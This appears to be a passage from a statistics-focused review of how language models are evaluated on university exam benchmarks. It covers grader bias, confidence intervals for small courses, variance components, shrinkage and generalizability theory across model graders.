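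All these studies compare the model's marks with those given by people, who also make mistakes. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by constructing answers whose correct marks were known in advance. Each of 15 science questions had a checklist of ten statements. Zhu built 210 short answers from random selections of these statements and replaced many of the omitted statements with sentences on the same topic that did not count towards the mark.

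The grader was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It produced usable output for 180 answers, and its marks on these had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct ones. It was wrong about fewer than 5% of the checklist items, but nearly all of its mistakes were too generous. It gave credit for 10.4% of the missing statements and overlooked only 0.1% of those present. This raised the average mark by almost half a point out of ten. Marking more answers would not remove this error, because the mistakes do not cancel out.

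If an answer needed five of the ten statements to pass, the grader made the right decision 93% of the time. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five might have removed much of the problem. Real exam answers are less tidy than Zhu's, and a larger model would probably make fewer mistakes. Still, the grader was lenient towards sentences that were on topic but beside the point, which is similar to what the EPFL staff complained about.

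Zhu also shows that a reliability figure can depend more on the answers than on the grader, as with the correlations in SciEx. KR-20, a common measure of how consistently the items of a test rank the answers, was 0.52 for both Claude's marks and the correct marks. In simulations with the same error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

### Correcting the average with a human-marked sample

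Researchers don't have to choose between trusting a model grader and replacing it. If people mark a random sample of the answers, the researchers can estimate how lenient or harsh the grader is and adjust the course score:

corrected score = average model mark on all answers + average of (human mark − model mark) on the sample

The simplest form of prediction-powered inference corrects a model grader's average using a random sample of answers that staff also mark. Suppose a model grader gives 400 answers from one course an average of 74%. The teaching staff mark 40 of them, chosen at random, and give an average of 58%. The model grader's average on the same 40 is 72%, which is 14 points too high, so the corrected score for all 400 is 74 − 14 = 60%.

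The staff's 58% is also an unbiased estimate of the course score, so the model grader is worth using only if it makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. If the human marks have a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error of the 58% is 35/√40, or about 5.5 points. The standard error of the corrected score depends instead on how much the differences between human and model marks vary. If those differences have a standard deviation of 27 points, the standard error is 27/√40, or about 4.3 points. Both figures ignore a small adjustment for drawing the 40 answers from a limited set of 400.

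If the two sets of marks vary equally, a standard deviation of 27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.7 between them, about what GPT-4V achieved on single questions in SciEx. Without a model grader, the staff would have to mark 67 answers instead of 40 to get the same precision. At EPFL's five minutes per answer, the model grader would save a little over two hours per course.

When the correlation between the model's marks and the human marks is below 0.5, this form of the correction makes the estimate less precise than using the human marks alone. GPT-4V's correlation for Claude's answers was 0.48, so under the same assumptions the researchers would have got a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring its marks. More refined versions of the correction give the model's marks less weight when they are less informative.

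The sample has to come from the same course, tested model and prompt as the score it corrects. In Mathematics of Data, GPT-4 marked its own step-by-step answers 13.3 points higher than the staff did, but it gave the metacognitive answers 68.9% when the staff gave them 94.5%. Subtracting 13.3 points from GPT-4's mark for the metacognitive answers would lower it to 55.6% and increase the error from 25.6 to 38.9 points.

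EPFL's staff marked 3,732 answers from 11 courses. The same number spread evenly over the 42 courses with open questions would have given almost 90 answers per course, enough for a separate correction in most of them. But Borges and colleagues would have needed volunteers from every course, and a few courses had too few open questions for any sample to help.

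## How uncertain a course score from a few questions is

In the two EPFL courses with only one open question each, GPT-4's majority grades were 100% and 33%, so it passed one course and failed the other. Even if both answers were graded without error, different questions could easily have reversed these results. This is sampling error, the part of a score that depends on which questions happened to be in the exam. Its size depends mainly on the number of questions and how much the marks vary.

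### The standard error of a course score

Suppose a course has a very large pool of possible questions, and a model would answer a share θ of them correctly. This share is the model's true score in the course. An exam contains n questions drawn at random from the pool. Each right answer earns 1 mark and each wrong answer earns 0.

The mark for one question is 1 with probability θ and 0 with probability 1 − θ, so its average is θ. Its variance, the average squared distance from θ, is

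θ(1 − θ)² + (1 − θ)θ² = θ(1 − θ)

The variances of independent marks add up, so the number of right answers has a variance of nθ(1 − θ). Dividing the number of right answers by n gives the course score and divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

Nobody knows θ, so the usual method uses the observed score p instead. The 95% confidence interval is then p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which the average of many independent marks follows closely. If researchers drew many exams from the pool and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals should contain θ.

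A model with 65 right answers out of 100 has a standard error of 4.8 points and an interval from 56% to 74%. Solving the formula for n shows how many questions a given margin of error m requires:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

A score of 65% has a margin of error of 10 points with about 87 independent questions and 5 points with about 350. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

### When the usual interval fails

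If a model answers one question and gets it right, p is 1 and the standard error is √(1 × 0/1) = 0. The interval then runs from 100% to 100%, although one right answer doesn't prove that the model knows the whole course. Ten right answers out of ten give the same interval. With nine out of ten, the interval runs from 71% to 109%.

The trouble comes from replacing θ with p, because in a small sample p can be far from θ. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. It contains every value of θ for which the observed score would be no more than 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from θ itself:

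(p − θ)² ≤ 1.96² × θ(1 − θ)/n

This is a quadratic inequality in θ. With z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For seven right answers out of ten, the middle of the interval is (0.7 + 0.192)/1.384 = 0.644. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096)/1.384 = 0.248. The interval therefore runs from about 40% to 89%, which includes both a clear fail and a very good mark.

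The Beta interval instead assumes that, before the exam, every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After k right answers out of n, θ has a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. For seven out of ten, the parameters are 8 and 4, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 39% to 89%. If the starting assumption is reasonable, there is a 95% probability that θ lies in this range. For a 95% confidence interval, the 95% is how often the method would produce a range containing θ over many exams, though people often misread it as the probability that θ lies in one particular range.

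| Right answers | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Beta interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% to 100% | 21% to 100% | 16% to 99% |
| 7 of 10 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% | 39% to 89% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 59% to 98% |
| 65 of 100 | 56% to 74% | 55% to 74% | 55% to 74% |

The choice of method for calculating the interval hardly matters for a score like 65% on 100 questions. It matters more with ten questions, but the interval is wide with any method.

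### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on simulated results in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal curve in the usual method.) They drew 100 true scores at random between 0 and 1, and for each one they generated 200 sets of results at each test length (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then checked whether the intervals for each of the 80,000 sets contained the true score.

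With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation under the same assumptions gives about 77% for ten questions and 50% for three. Most of the shortfall comes from tests where the model gets everything right or everything wrong, which gives the interval zero width. When all true scores are equally likely, this happens in about 18% of ten-question tests and half of three-question tests.

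Coverage of the Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to 95% at all four test lengths. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed marks, did poorly on short tests. If all the observed marks are 1, every new sample is all 1s and the interval has zero width. Borges and colleagues used the bootstrap for their error bars, which is reasonable for groups of several hundred questions but would not work for their smallest courses.

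The simulation makes true scores near 0 or 100% as likely as any other, though few models may have such scores in a university course. The usual interval does better with a more typical score. For a true score of 65% and ten questions, it contains the true score 89% of the time, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues found much the same pattern with fixed true scores of 50, 80 and 95%.

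They accept that the usual method works when there are enough independent questions, but they decline to name a minimum because it depends on the circumstances and the better methods are just as easy to use. The problem also occurs with real results. On 20 tasks where models had to spell out text using 26 tools, one for each letter, the usual method gave some intervals with no width and others that went beyond 100%.

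### Several parts of one problem

All these intervals assume that the questions are independent. Exam questions often come in groups, such as four parts about the same electrical circuit. One mistake about the circuit may make all four answers wrong, so they provide less information than answers to four unrelated questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for such cases. It adds a term for questions from the same group:

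clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average mark, and the sum runs over every pair of different questions i and j in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If two marks in a group are both above average or both below it, the product of their differences from the average is positive, which increases the standard error.

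In an invented exam with five problems of four parts each, a model solves three problems completely and gets nothing right in the other two, so it scores 12 out of 20, or 60%. The ordinary standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or 11.0 points. Each problem has 12 ordered pairs of parts, with a product of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 per pair in the solved problems and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in the failed ones. The sum is 3 × 12 × 0.16 + 2 × 12 × 0.36 = 14.4, and the clustered standard error is √(0.012 + 14.4/400), or 21.9 points. This equals the standard error for five independent questions, because the parts of each problem are either all right or all wrong.

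Results on parts of the same problem are usually correlated, but not perfectly. If the model gets 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0 parts right in the five problems, it again scores 60%, but the clustered standard error is 15.2 points. The 20 parts are then about as informative as ten independent questions.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three common benchmarks. The clustered error was 10% larger than the unclustered one on a test with several questions about each reading passage, and three times as large on another such test. It was almost twice as large on a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages.

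A university exam may also have only five or six problems. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. The only method that remained reliable in their simulations was a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own success rate, and these rates vary around the language model's overall score.

An EPFL course with 40 questions may contain only ten separate problems split into parts, and the published counts do not include the number of problems. Asking the model each part separately probably makes its answers somewhat less alike than a student's would be, but the parts still share a topic and a set of facts.

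The multiple-choice questions in LEXam may have a similar problem. Fan and colleagues report that Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 68.6% on the 385 four-option questions, with a standard error of 2.37 points, which matches the formula for independent questions. If some of these recombined questions share material, the true standard error is larger.

### Running the model again

A language model may answer the same question correctly today and wrongly tomorrow. Miller separates this run-to-run variation from the variation between questions:

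variance of the course score = (variance between questions + average variance between runs) / n

The variance between questions measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question. The variance between runs measures how much the mark for a single question changes when the model answers it again.

In Miller's example, answers are either right or wrong, and the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance between runs is 1/6, which add up to 1/4, or θ(1 − θ) for a true score of 50%. The standard error of a single run therefore already includes both sources, and adding a separate allowance for run-to-run variation would count it twice.

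Averaging K runs divides the variance between runs by K but doesn't change the variance from the choice of questions. With ten questions, the standard error in this example falls from 15.8 points for one run to 11.2 points for four, and it would be 9.1 points even with an unlimited number of runs. Adding questions reduces both kinds of variance.

Counting eight answers to each of ten questions as 80 independent results understates the uncertainty. In the same example, it gives a standard error of 5.6 points, although repeating the questions can never reduce the standard error below 9.1. *evalci*, a software library for analysing benchmark results (Chandrahas, 2026), avoids this by resampling all the answers to a question together. The majority vote at EPFL raises a different issue, because it measures how well the vote performs, not how well the model performs on average.

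Researchers can make a model's answers more consistent by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in its output. Borges and colleagues set it to 0.8, while Fan and colleagues set it to 0 for all but the reasoning models. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce the error. In a version of his example with true-or-false questions, the model at temperature 0 always gives the answer it would otherwise give more often. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays the same, and averaging several runs can no longer reduce it.

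### Partial marks and unequal points

Marks between 0 and 1 vary less than marks that can only be 0 or 1, so the formula for right-or-wrong answers overstates the standard error. The general formula s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the observed marks, still works.

In the EPFL study, GPT-4 averaged 66.4% on the 2,119 open questions with the step-by-step prompt. The 95% margin of error was 1.4 points, which implies that the marks had a standard deviation of about 33 points. If answers had been marked only right or wrong, the same average would have given a standard deviation of 47 points. Partial marks therefore roughly halve the number of questions needed for a given margin, to about 42 for a margin of 10 points and 167 for a margin of 5.

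Part of this gain comes from the grader, because GPT-4 tends to give the two middle grades, which brings the marks closer together whether or not the answers are similar. In Software Engineering, the margin for GPT-4's step-by-step answers was 9.0 points when the teaching staff marked them and 4.8 points when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 marked so much more leniently in this course that the two intervals do not overlap. The intervals show how the score might change with other questions, but they do not allow for a grader who is too strict or too lenient.

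The Wilson and simple Beta intervals do not apply to partial marks, because they assume that every answer is right or wrong. For a course with 30 or more questions, the standard error s/√n is usually good enough, where s is the standard deviation of the question scores. With five questions, the estimate of s is unreliable, and with one question, s cannot be calculated.

If questions are worth different numbers of points, the expensive ones dominate the score. An exam has roughly as much information as this number of equally weighted questions:

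(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

where each w is the maximum for one question. This assumes that the questions are independent and that the percentage marks vary equally on all of them. The invented exam from the start, with five one-point definitions and a ten-point proof, has six questions. The formula gives 15²/(5 + 100), or about two. Exams like those in SciEx, where researchers add up points, can therefore be less informative than their number of questions suggests.

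### How many questions the courses have

The number of open questions in an EPFL course ranges from 1 to 478. The table groups the 42 courses by that number and shows how many GPT-4 passed with a 50% pass mark, using the majority grade. The counts are calculated from the course results published by Borges and colleagues.

| Open questions in the course | Courses | Questions in total | Courses passed |
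|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 15 | 64 | 9 (60%) |
| 10 to 49 | 16 | 459 | 14 (88%) |
| 50 to 478 | 11 | 1,596 | 9 (82%) |
| All | 42 | 2,119 | 32 (76%) |

The recount gives 76%, close to the published 77%, if we assume that GPT-4 passed one online physics course with three questions. Its scores in that course ranged from 55% to 100% depending on the prompt.

Each course has the same weight in this figure, whether it has one question or 478. The 15 smallest courses contain only 3% of the open questions, but they lower the pass rate from 85% to 76%.

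Leaving out the small courses is not necessarily fairer. GPT-4 averaged about 52% on their 64 questions and about 65% on all the others, so these courses may really have been harder for it. Almost all of them are online courses, which mostly use multiple-choice questions. Weighting courses by their number of questions would not help either, because a single physics course would then make up almost a quarter of the result. Reporting both pass rates, with the number of questions in each course, would be better.

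If the marks in every course had a standard deviation of 33 points, 15 of the 42 courses would have enough open questions for a margin of error of about 10 points, and three would have enough for a margin of 5. The multiple-choice results are based on more questions, between 20 and 676 per course. Even so, GPT-4's score of 90% in the course with the fewest questions has a Wilson interval from 70% to 97%, assuming each answer was marked either right or wrong.

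The number of questions per course also varies widely in LEXam. Fan and colleagues set aside five questions as prompt examples from each of the sixty courses that had at least ten open questions, so a course with exactly ten had only five left for testing. The published counts of test questions range from one, in the introduction to Swiss law, to at least 125, in the history of economic law. The multiple-choice experiment with longer lists of options includes many more questions from the introduction to Swiss law, but only one each from two other courses.

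GPT-5 scored 70.2% overall on LEXam's open questions, with a standard error of 0.41 points over 2,541 questions. If its marks varied as much within a course as they do overall, its score on a course with 25 questions would have a standard error about ten times as large. The margin of error for that course would be about 8 points, compared with less than 1 for the whole benchmark.

### Wrong verdicts near the pass mark

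Turning a score into a pass or fail hides how close it was to the pass mark. Suppose that a model has a true score of 55% in a course and takes a ten-question exam that requires five right answers. It fails if it gets four or fewer right:

P(fail) = sum over k from 0 to 4 of (10 choose k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.26

On a ten-question exam with a pass mark of 50%, a model with a true score of 55% should pass but fails about one time in four. The opposite mistake is more common, since a model with a true score of 45% should fail but passes about half the time. The rates differ because exactly five right answers count as a pass. If the exam required six, the model with a true score of 55% would fail about half the time.

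| Questions | Model with a true score of 55% fails | Model with a true score of 45% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 50% |
| 50 | 20% | 28% |
| 100 | 13% | 18% |
| 350 | 3% | 3% |

These figures assume that the questions are independent, and errors would be more frequent if some were related. Errors are much rarer for models whose true scores are far from the pass mark. For example, a model with a true score of 80% would fail the ten-question exam less than 1% of the time.

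Some EPFL results were very close to the pass mark. In one online physics course, GPT-4 scored 50% on 40 multiple-choice questions, which counted as a pass, but one more wrong answer would have made it a fail. The Wilson interval for 20 right answers out of 40 runs from 35% to 65%.

A similar check is possible for the 27 courses with at least ten open questions. With the estimated standard deviation of 33 points, the 95% interval lies entirely above the 50% pass mark in 18 courses. In the other nine it includes 50%, so the pass or fail result could have been different with other questions. These nine are all four courses that GPT-4 failed and five of the 23 that it passed. The same nine are uncertain for any standard deviation between 25 and 40 points.

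On this evidence, GPT-4 clearly passed two thirds of the 27 courses and did not clearly fail any. The calculation doesn't account for errors in GPT-4's marking or for questions that are related to each other, so more courses probably have uncertain results than it shows.

### If the exam is all that matters

A reasonable objection is that universities do not treat a student's exam as a random sample from a pool of questions, and the mark is final. Similarly, if a model has answered every question on the 2023 exam, its score has no sampling error as a record of that exam.

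This is correct, and it would be a mistake to add a margin for other possible questions to some claims. For example, ChatGPT got 20.5 points on the algorithms exam in Tübingen, apart from any marking mistakes, and a student who had handed in those answers would have passed.

The objection is weaker for the claim that a model can pass a particular exam, because the model could score differently on another run. In Miller's example, fixing the ten questions removes the variance of 1/12 between questions but leaves the variance of 1/6 between runs, so the standard error of a single run is still 12.9 points. With the questions fixed, averaging enough runs would bring this error close to zero.

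It does not help with claims about what a model knows of the course, or whether students could use the model to pass next year. Both claims are about questions that were not on the exam, which is why Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger, unseen population. If a lecturer sets the same questions again, however, the old score is a good guide to the next one.

This defence applies to SciEx, which contains whole exams. It mostly does not apply to the EPFL study, because the questions left in a course after cleaning do not make up a complete exam that a student took. They are not a random sample of the course's questions either, because questions with diagrams are missing. A confidence interval does not account for that.

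## Separating course differences, question noise and grader effects

If a model's true score is exactly 65% in each of 20 university courses, and it answers ten questions per course, each course score has a standard error of 15.1 points. Its best and worst scores will typically be about 56 points apart, even though all the courses are equally hard for it. With 100 questions per course, the gap would still be about 18 points.

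Someone who saw only the 20 scores could easily explain the gap by saying, for example, that the model is strong in databases and weak in networks. Sorting the courses by score makes this mistake more likely. Fan and colleagues compare the ten LEXam courses with the highest average scores to the ten with the lowest, and report that all groups of models do much better in the top ten. Some of that difference is probably real, but sorting guarantees a gap. In the imaginary example, the average score in the ten best courses would be about 23 points higher than in the ten worst.

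### How much of the spread is real

Course scores differ partly because the model's true scores differ and partly because of which questions the exams contained. Luck with the questions in a course is unrelated to the true score there, so the two variances add up:

observed variance between courses = variance of true scores + average sampling variance

Each term on the right is a variance component, the part of the spread that comes from one source. The sampling variance of a course is the square of its standard error, so researchers can estimate the true variance by subtracting sampling variance from the observed variance.

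This table applies the formula to GPT-4's majority-vote results in the course tables of Borges and colleagues. The figures for open answers assume that marks for single questions have a standard deviation of 33 points, as estimated earlier. All figures are standard deviations in points.

| Courses | Observed | Expected from sampling | Estimate for true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 with multiple-choice questions | 14.9 | 5.9 | 13.6 |
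| 27 with at least ten open questions | 13.5 | 5.7 | 12.3 |
| 15 with fewer than ten open questions | 24.8 | 20.0 | 14.8 |

Most of the spread in scores between the larger courses reflected real differences. Even if related questions doubled every standard error, the true multiple-choice scores would still have a standard deviation of about 9 points. In the 15 smallest courses, sampling accounts for about two thirds of the observed variance. The estimated standard deviation of their true scores is 14.8 points, but this estimate is so rough that the actual value could be close to zero.

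"Real" only means that the differences would remain with new questions from the same courses and the same grader. GPT-4 marked the open answers, so if it was more lenient in some courses than in others, that difference in leniency would be included in the formula's estimate of differences in true scores.

### Shrinkage

A very high score on ten questions is probably partly luck, so the best guess for the true score is closer to the average. Shrinkage makes this adjustment:

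adjusted score = overall average + w × (course score − overall average)

w = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + sampling variance of this course)

Suppose the overall average is 65% and the true course scores have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so their variance is 64. A course score from ten questions has a sampling variance of 0.65 × 0.35/10, or 227.5 in squared percentage points. The weight w is then 64/(64 + 227.5), or 0.22, and a course with an observed score of 90% gets an estimate of 65 + 0.22 × 25, or about 70%.

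| Questions in the course | Weight w | Adjusted score for a course observed at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 70% |
| 30 | 0.46 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.74 | 83% |
| 300 | 0.89 | 87% |

Across many ten-question courses, shrinkage would reduce the typical error from 15.1 to 7.1 points. It has an even larger effect on the two EPFL courses with one open question each. If true scores vary as much among these courses as among the larger ones, GPT-4's scores of 100% and 33% become about 70% and 62%.

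The method assumes that true scores are roughly normally distributed around a common average, and that the number of questions in a course is unrelated to how hard the course is for the model. It also needs enough courses to estimate the variance of the true scores. The EPFL results probably break the second assumption, because GPT-4 did worse on open questions in the smallest courses, most of which were online. Pulling the small courses' scores towards the overall average might therefore make those courses look too easy, and it would be better to pull them towards the average of other online courses.

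A more serious objection is that shrinkage hides unusual courses, which may be the ones a university most needs to know about. If a course has a true score of 90%, its adjusted score after ten questions will be about 70% on average. The adjusted scores also vary less than the true ones. In the ten-question example, their standard deviation is under 4 points, compared with 8 for the true scores.

Shrinkage is particularly unsuitable for pass or fail decisions. In the same example, a model that got all ten questions wrong would get an adjusted score of 51% and pass if the threshold were 50%. A result that bad should make researchers doubt that the course resembles the others. To avoid hiding such cases, they can publish the raw score and the number of questions next to the adjusted score, and ask more questions in courses that stand out.

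### Why the causes are hard to separate

At EPFL, Borges and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse in courses with mathematical derivations and better in those that required code or text. Scores may also depend on the exam's language, question format and year, on local conventions, and on the grader's severity, which varied from course to course at EPFL. These features often occur together, so a comparison of courses on one feature is confounded by the others.

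On LEXam's open questions, models scored higher in English than in German, and higher on international and general topics than on Swiss law. The counts of test questions show why the two gaps are hard to tell apart:

| Language | Swiss law | International law | General topics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,587 | 141 | 377 | 2,105 |
| English | 9 | 369 | 58 | 436 |

Three quarters of the German questions concern Swiss law, but only 2% of the English ones do. Suppose a model scores 50% on Swiss law and 65% on everything else in both languages. It would average 54% in German and 65% in English, an 11-point gap even though language has no effect. If it scored 50% in German and 65% in English on every topic, it would average 50% on Swiss law and 57% on the rest.

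Comparing the English and German questions within international law would help, but questions in the same area can still come from different courses. Among general interdisciplinary topics, for example, all 37 English questions come from legal theory and legal sociology, while 125 of the 193 German ones come from the history of economic law. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the language gap probably also reflects differences in legal reasoning, and that they would need high-quality translations to separate these from the effect of language. They avoided translating the exams because small changes in meaning can change a legal question.

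The gaps between legal areas have the same problem. Models did better on interdisciplinary open questions than on those in criminal or private law, but only one of the 231 interdisciplinary test questions concerns Swiss law. Public law was among the models' better areas on open questions but among their worst on 16-option multiple-choice questions. The format could explain this reversal, but the multiple-choice questions also come from a different mix of courses, and 91.5% of them concern Swiss law.

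Scores also fell on more recent exams, especially from 2019 onwards. Fan and colleagues warn that the set of courses changed from year to year. US business law, for instance, supplied 62 test questions from 2022 but none from the two years before. Older exams may also have had more time to enter training data.

Course differences may also explain much of the gap between GPT-4's English and French scores in the EPFL study. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 averaged 63.2% in English and 48.0% in French, but on open answers it did slightly better in French (67.3% against 65.4%). A general weakness in French should have lowered both French scores. Borges and colleagues note that the courses in the two languages mostly do not overlap. The published margin of error implies only about 370 French multiple-choice questions, so a few hard courses could have produced much of the gap.

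They also ran a more controlled test, keeping each multiple-choice question the same and changing the language of the instructions. GPT-4 scored 53.1% on the French questions with French instructions and 51.9% with English ones. Course differences cannot explain this small gap because the questions were identical. But the test does not show whether French questions are harder for GPT-4 than the same questions in English.

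### Averaging over questions or over courses

A study can average over all questions, which gives more weight to courses with more questions, or average the course scores, which gives every course the same weight. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one course has 400 questions and four others have 25 each. Model A scores 70% in the large course and 50% in the others, while model B scores 60% in all five. A leads by 66% to 60% when the average is taken over questions, but B leads by 60% to 54% when it is taken over courses.

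At EPFL, two courses supply 780 of the 2,119 open questions, or 37%. This happens to have little effect on GPT-4's average score, which is 64.4% over questions and 62.9% over courses. One computer science course supplies 676 of the 3,460 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 scored 82.1% on those questions, and excluding them lowers its average over questions from 67.6% to 64.1%.

The average over questions estimates how well a model would do on more questions from the same mix of courses. That suits a study of the whole question collection, but the mix depends on how much material each lecturer supplied. The average of the course scores better describes how a model would do in a typical course, although courses with very few questions make it noisy.

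The two averages also need different error bars. GPT-4's multiple-choice average has a margin of error of about 1.6 points if new questions would come from the same 35 courses. If the courses are a sample from a wider set, the margin for the average over courses is 1.96 × 14.9/√35, or about 5 points. By the formula given earlier for exams with unequal points, the average over the 2,119 open questions is only about as informative about courses in general as an average over ten courses of equal size. The 5-point margin also assumes a random sample of courses, but the EPFL courses came from volunteers.

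### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory extends this way of splitting variance to several sources at once. Researchers in educational measurement developed it to find out how much of the spread in test scores comes from students and how much from tasks and raters.

A G study first estimates the variance components. It works best with a crossed design, in which every rater marks every answer, because otherwise researchers cannot tell a harsh rater from a weak set of answers. A decision (D) study then uses these estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with different numbers of tasks or raters.

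*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied this method to writing by 30 American college students of Chinese. Each student wrote two stories and two email replies. Two human raters and seven language models marked all 120 texts. The human raters' scores were more reliable overall, but the models were reasonably consistent under some conditions, particularly for the stories. Combining human and model marks improved reliability.

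In an exam benchmark, the tested model takes the place of the student. Its mark on one question from one grader depends on:

- how good the model is overall
- how hard the question is and how severe the grader is
- whether this model does unusually well on this question
- whether this grader favours this model
- combinations of question and grader, and chance variation between runs

When all models answer the same questions and the same graders mark them, a hard question or a severe grader affects every model and largely cancels out in a comparison. The remaining error variance for one model's average is

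error variance = MQ/n_q + MG/n_g + R/(n_q × n_g)

MQ is the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular questions, and MG is the variance from graders favouring particular models. R combines what is left, including run-to-run variation when each grader marks each answer once. The numbers of questions and graders are n_q and n_g. The generalizability coefficient compares the error with the variance M between the models' true scores:

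coefficient = M / (M + error variance)

It runs from 0, where the differences between models are all noise, to 1, where they are all real. Many researchers treat 0.8 as good enough.

This invented example uses a 100-point scale, with M = 100, MQ = 600, MG = 25 and R = 300. The last column gives the smallest difference between two models' scores that is statistically significant at the 95% confidence level, calculated as 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

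| Graders | Questions | Error variance | Coefficient | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 34.0 | 0.75 | 16.2 points |
| 1 | 300 | 28.0 | 0.78 | 14.7 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | 25.0 | 0.80 | 13.9 points |
| 3 | 100 | 15.3 | 0.87 | 10.9 points |

The second and fourth designs both need 300 marks per model, but three graders with 100 questions each give a much more precise comparison than one grader with 300.

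Comparing a score with a pass mark requires a stricter calculation because grader severity no longer cancels out. If severity has a variance of 36 in this example, the error with a single grader cannot fall below √(25 + 36), or about 7.8 points, however many questions the model answers.

### Why more questions cannot remove a grader's bias

Adding questions shrinks every error term in the formula except MG/n_g. Suppose a grader gives one model an average of five points too many because of its writing style. Asking 10,000 questions instead of 100 would measure the inflated score more precisely, but it would not remove the extra five points. With one grader and unlimited questions, the coefficient cannot exceed M/(M + MG).

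Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this ceiling for several benchmarks of open-ended chat questions. The main experiment tested 14 language models with three prompt set-ups each, giving 42 systems. Nine model graders marked each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, using the same general instructions throughout. Anand analysed about 350,000 marks.

When the marking was first repeated, the service that ran the graders returned stored copies of their earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats. Checking the reply identifiers exposed the copies, which would otherwise have made the graders look almost perfectly consistent.

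Three of the nine graders were included to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an older one, and a second copy of a model already in the group, run through another provider. The table compares results from all nine graders with results from only the other six, which are current models. Three of the question sets are public benchmarks, and Anand built the fourth from questions on which systems differed strongly. "Graders needed" is the number of graders required to reach a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 questions and three runs.

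| Question set | Ceiling for one grader (nine graders) | Graders needed | Ceiling for one grader (six current graders) | Graders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 25 | 0.80 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 7 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Anand's own set | 0.75 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 |

With the six current graders, a single grader could reach the 0.8 threshold on three of the four sets. On MT-Bench the ceiling is 0.798, so Anand concludes that no number of questions would be enough. A ceiling must exist mathematically, but it could be on either side of 0.8, since the 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87.

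The ceiling also depended on how the graders worked. Anand replaced the general instructions with MT-Bench's own, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and include reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of graders needed fell from 18 to 3. Anand changed the instructions, the scale and the reference answers together, so the experiment does not show which of them helped. But it gives some reason to expect higher ceilings for university exams, where graders usually have a reference answer.

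In a further experiment, which the title refers to, the graders chose the better of two answers instead of giving marks. They agreed far more about which systems were good, and the ceiling rose to 0.99. The main analysis had only four graders and 11 systems, but even the lower end of the ceiling's interval (0.93) is above every ceiling for marks under the general instructions. The graders favoured whichever answer came first, so the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

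Pairwise comparison would suit a study meant only to rank models, but it doesn't produce a course score, because the better of two answers may still deserve a fail.

A grader's bias towards its own answers explained less than 5% of the disagreement about systems, so excluding self-marking would not solve the problem. Using human graders would not solve it either. In older data on 16 systems that summarised news articles, Anand found that human experts disagreed more than model graders about which systems were good, relative to the real differences between systems. Having one expert mark every answer in a benchmark would therefore also limit how reliably it could compare systems.

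Anand calculates that, for a fixed number of marks, it is best to use several graders and a single run. The best use of 120 marks per system on MT-Bench is 30 questions with four graders, and the best use of 1,080 is 108 questions with ten. These figures depend on the graders and questions in the study, and a law exam could need a different balance.

### Errors that graders share

Adding graders helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If all of them overrate the same model, the analysis counts the shared bias as part of that model's true score. The coefficient may then be high even though the marks are wrong.

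Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found errors of this kind when they asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models agreed more with each other than with trained human raters. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the variation in how far the ratings were from measures of pupils' learning, and combining several models made the ratings match learning less well. The models had no reference answers, so their errors were probably more alike than they would be on a law or physics exam.

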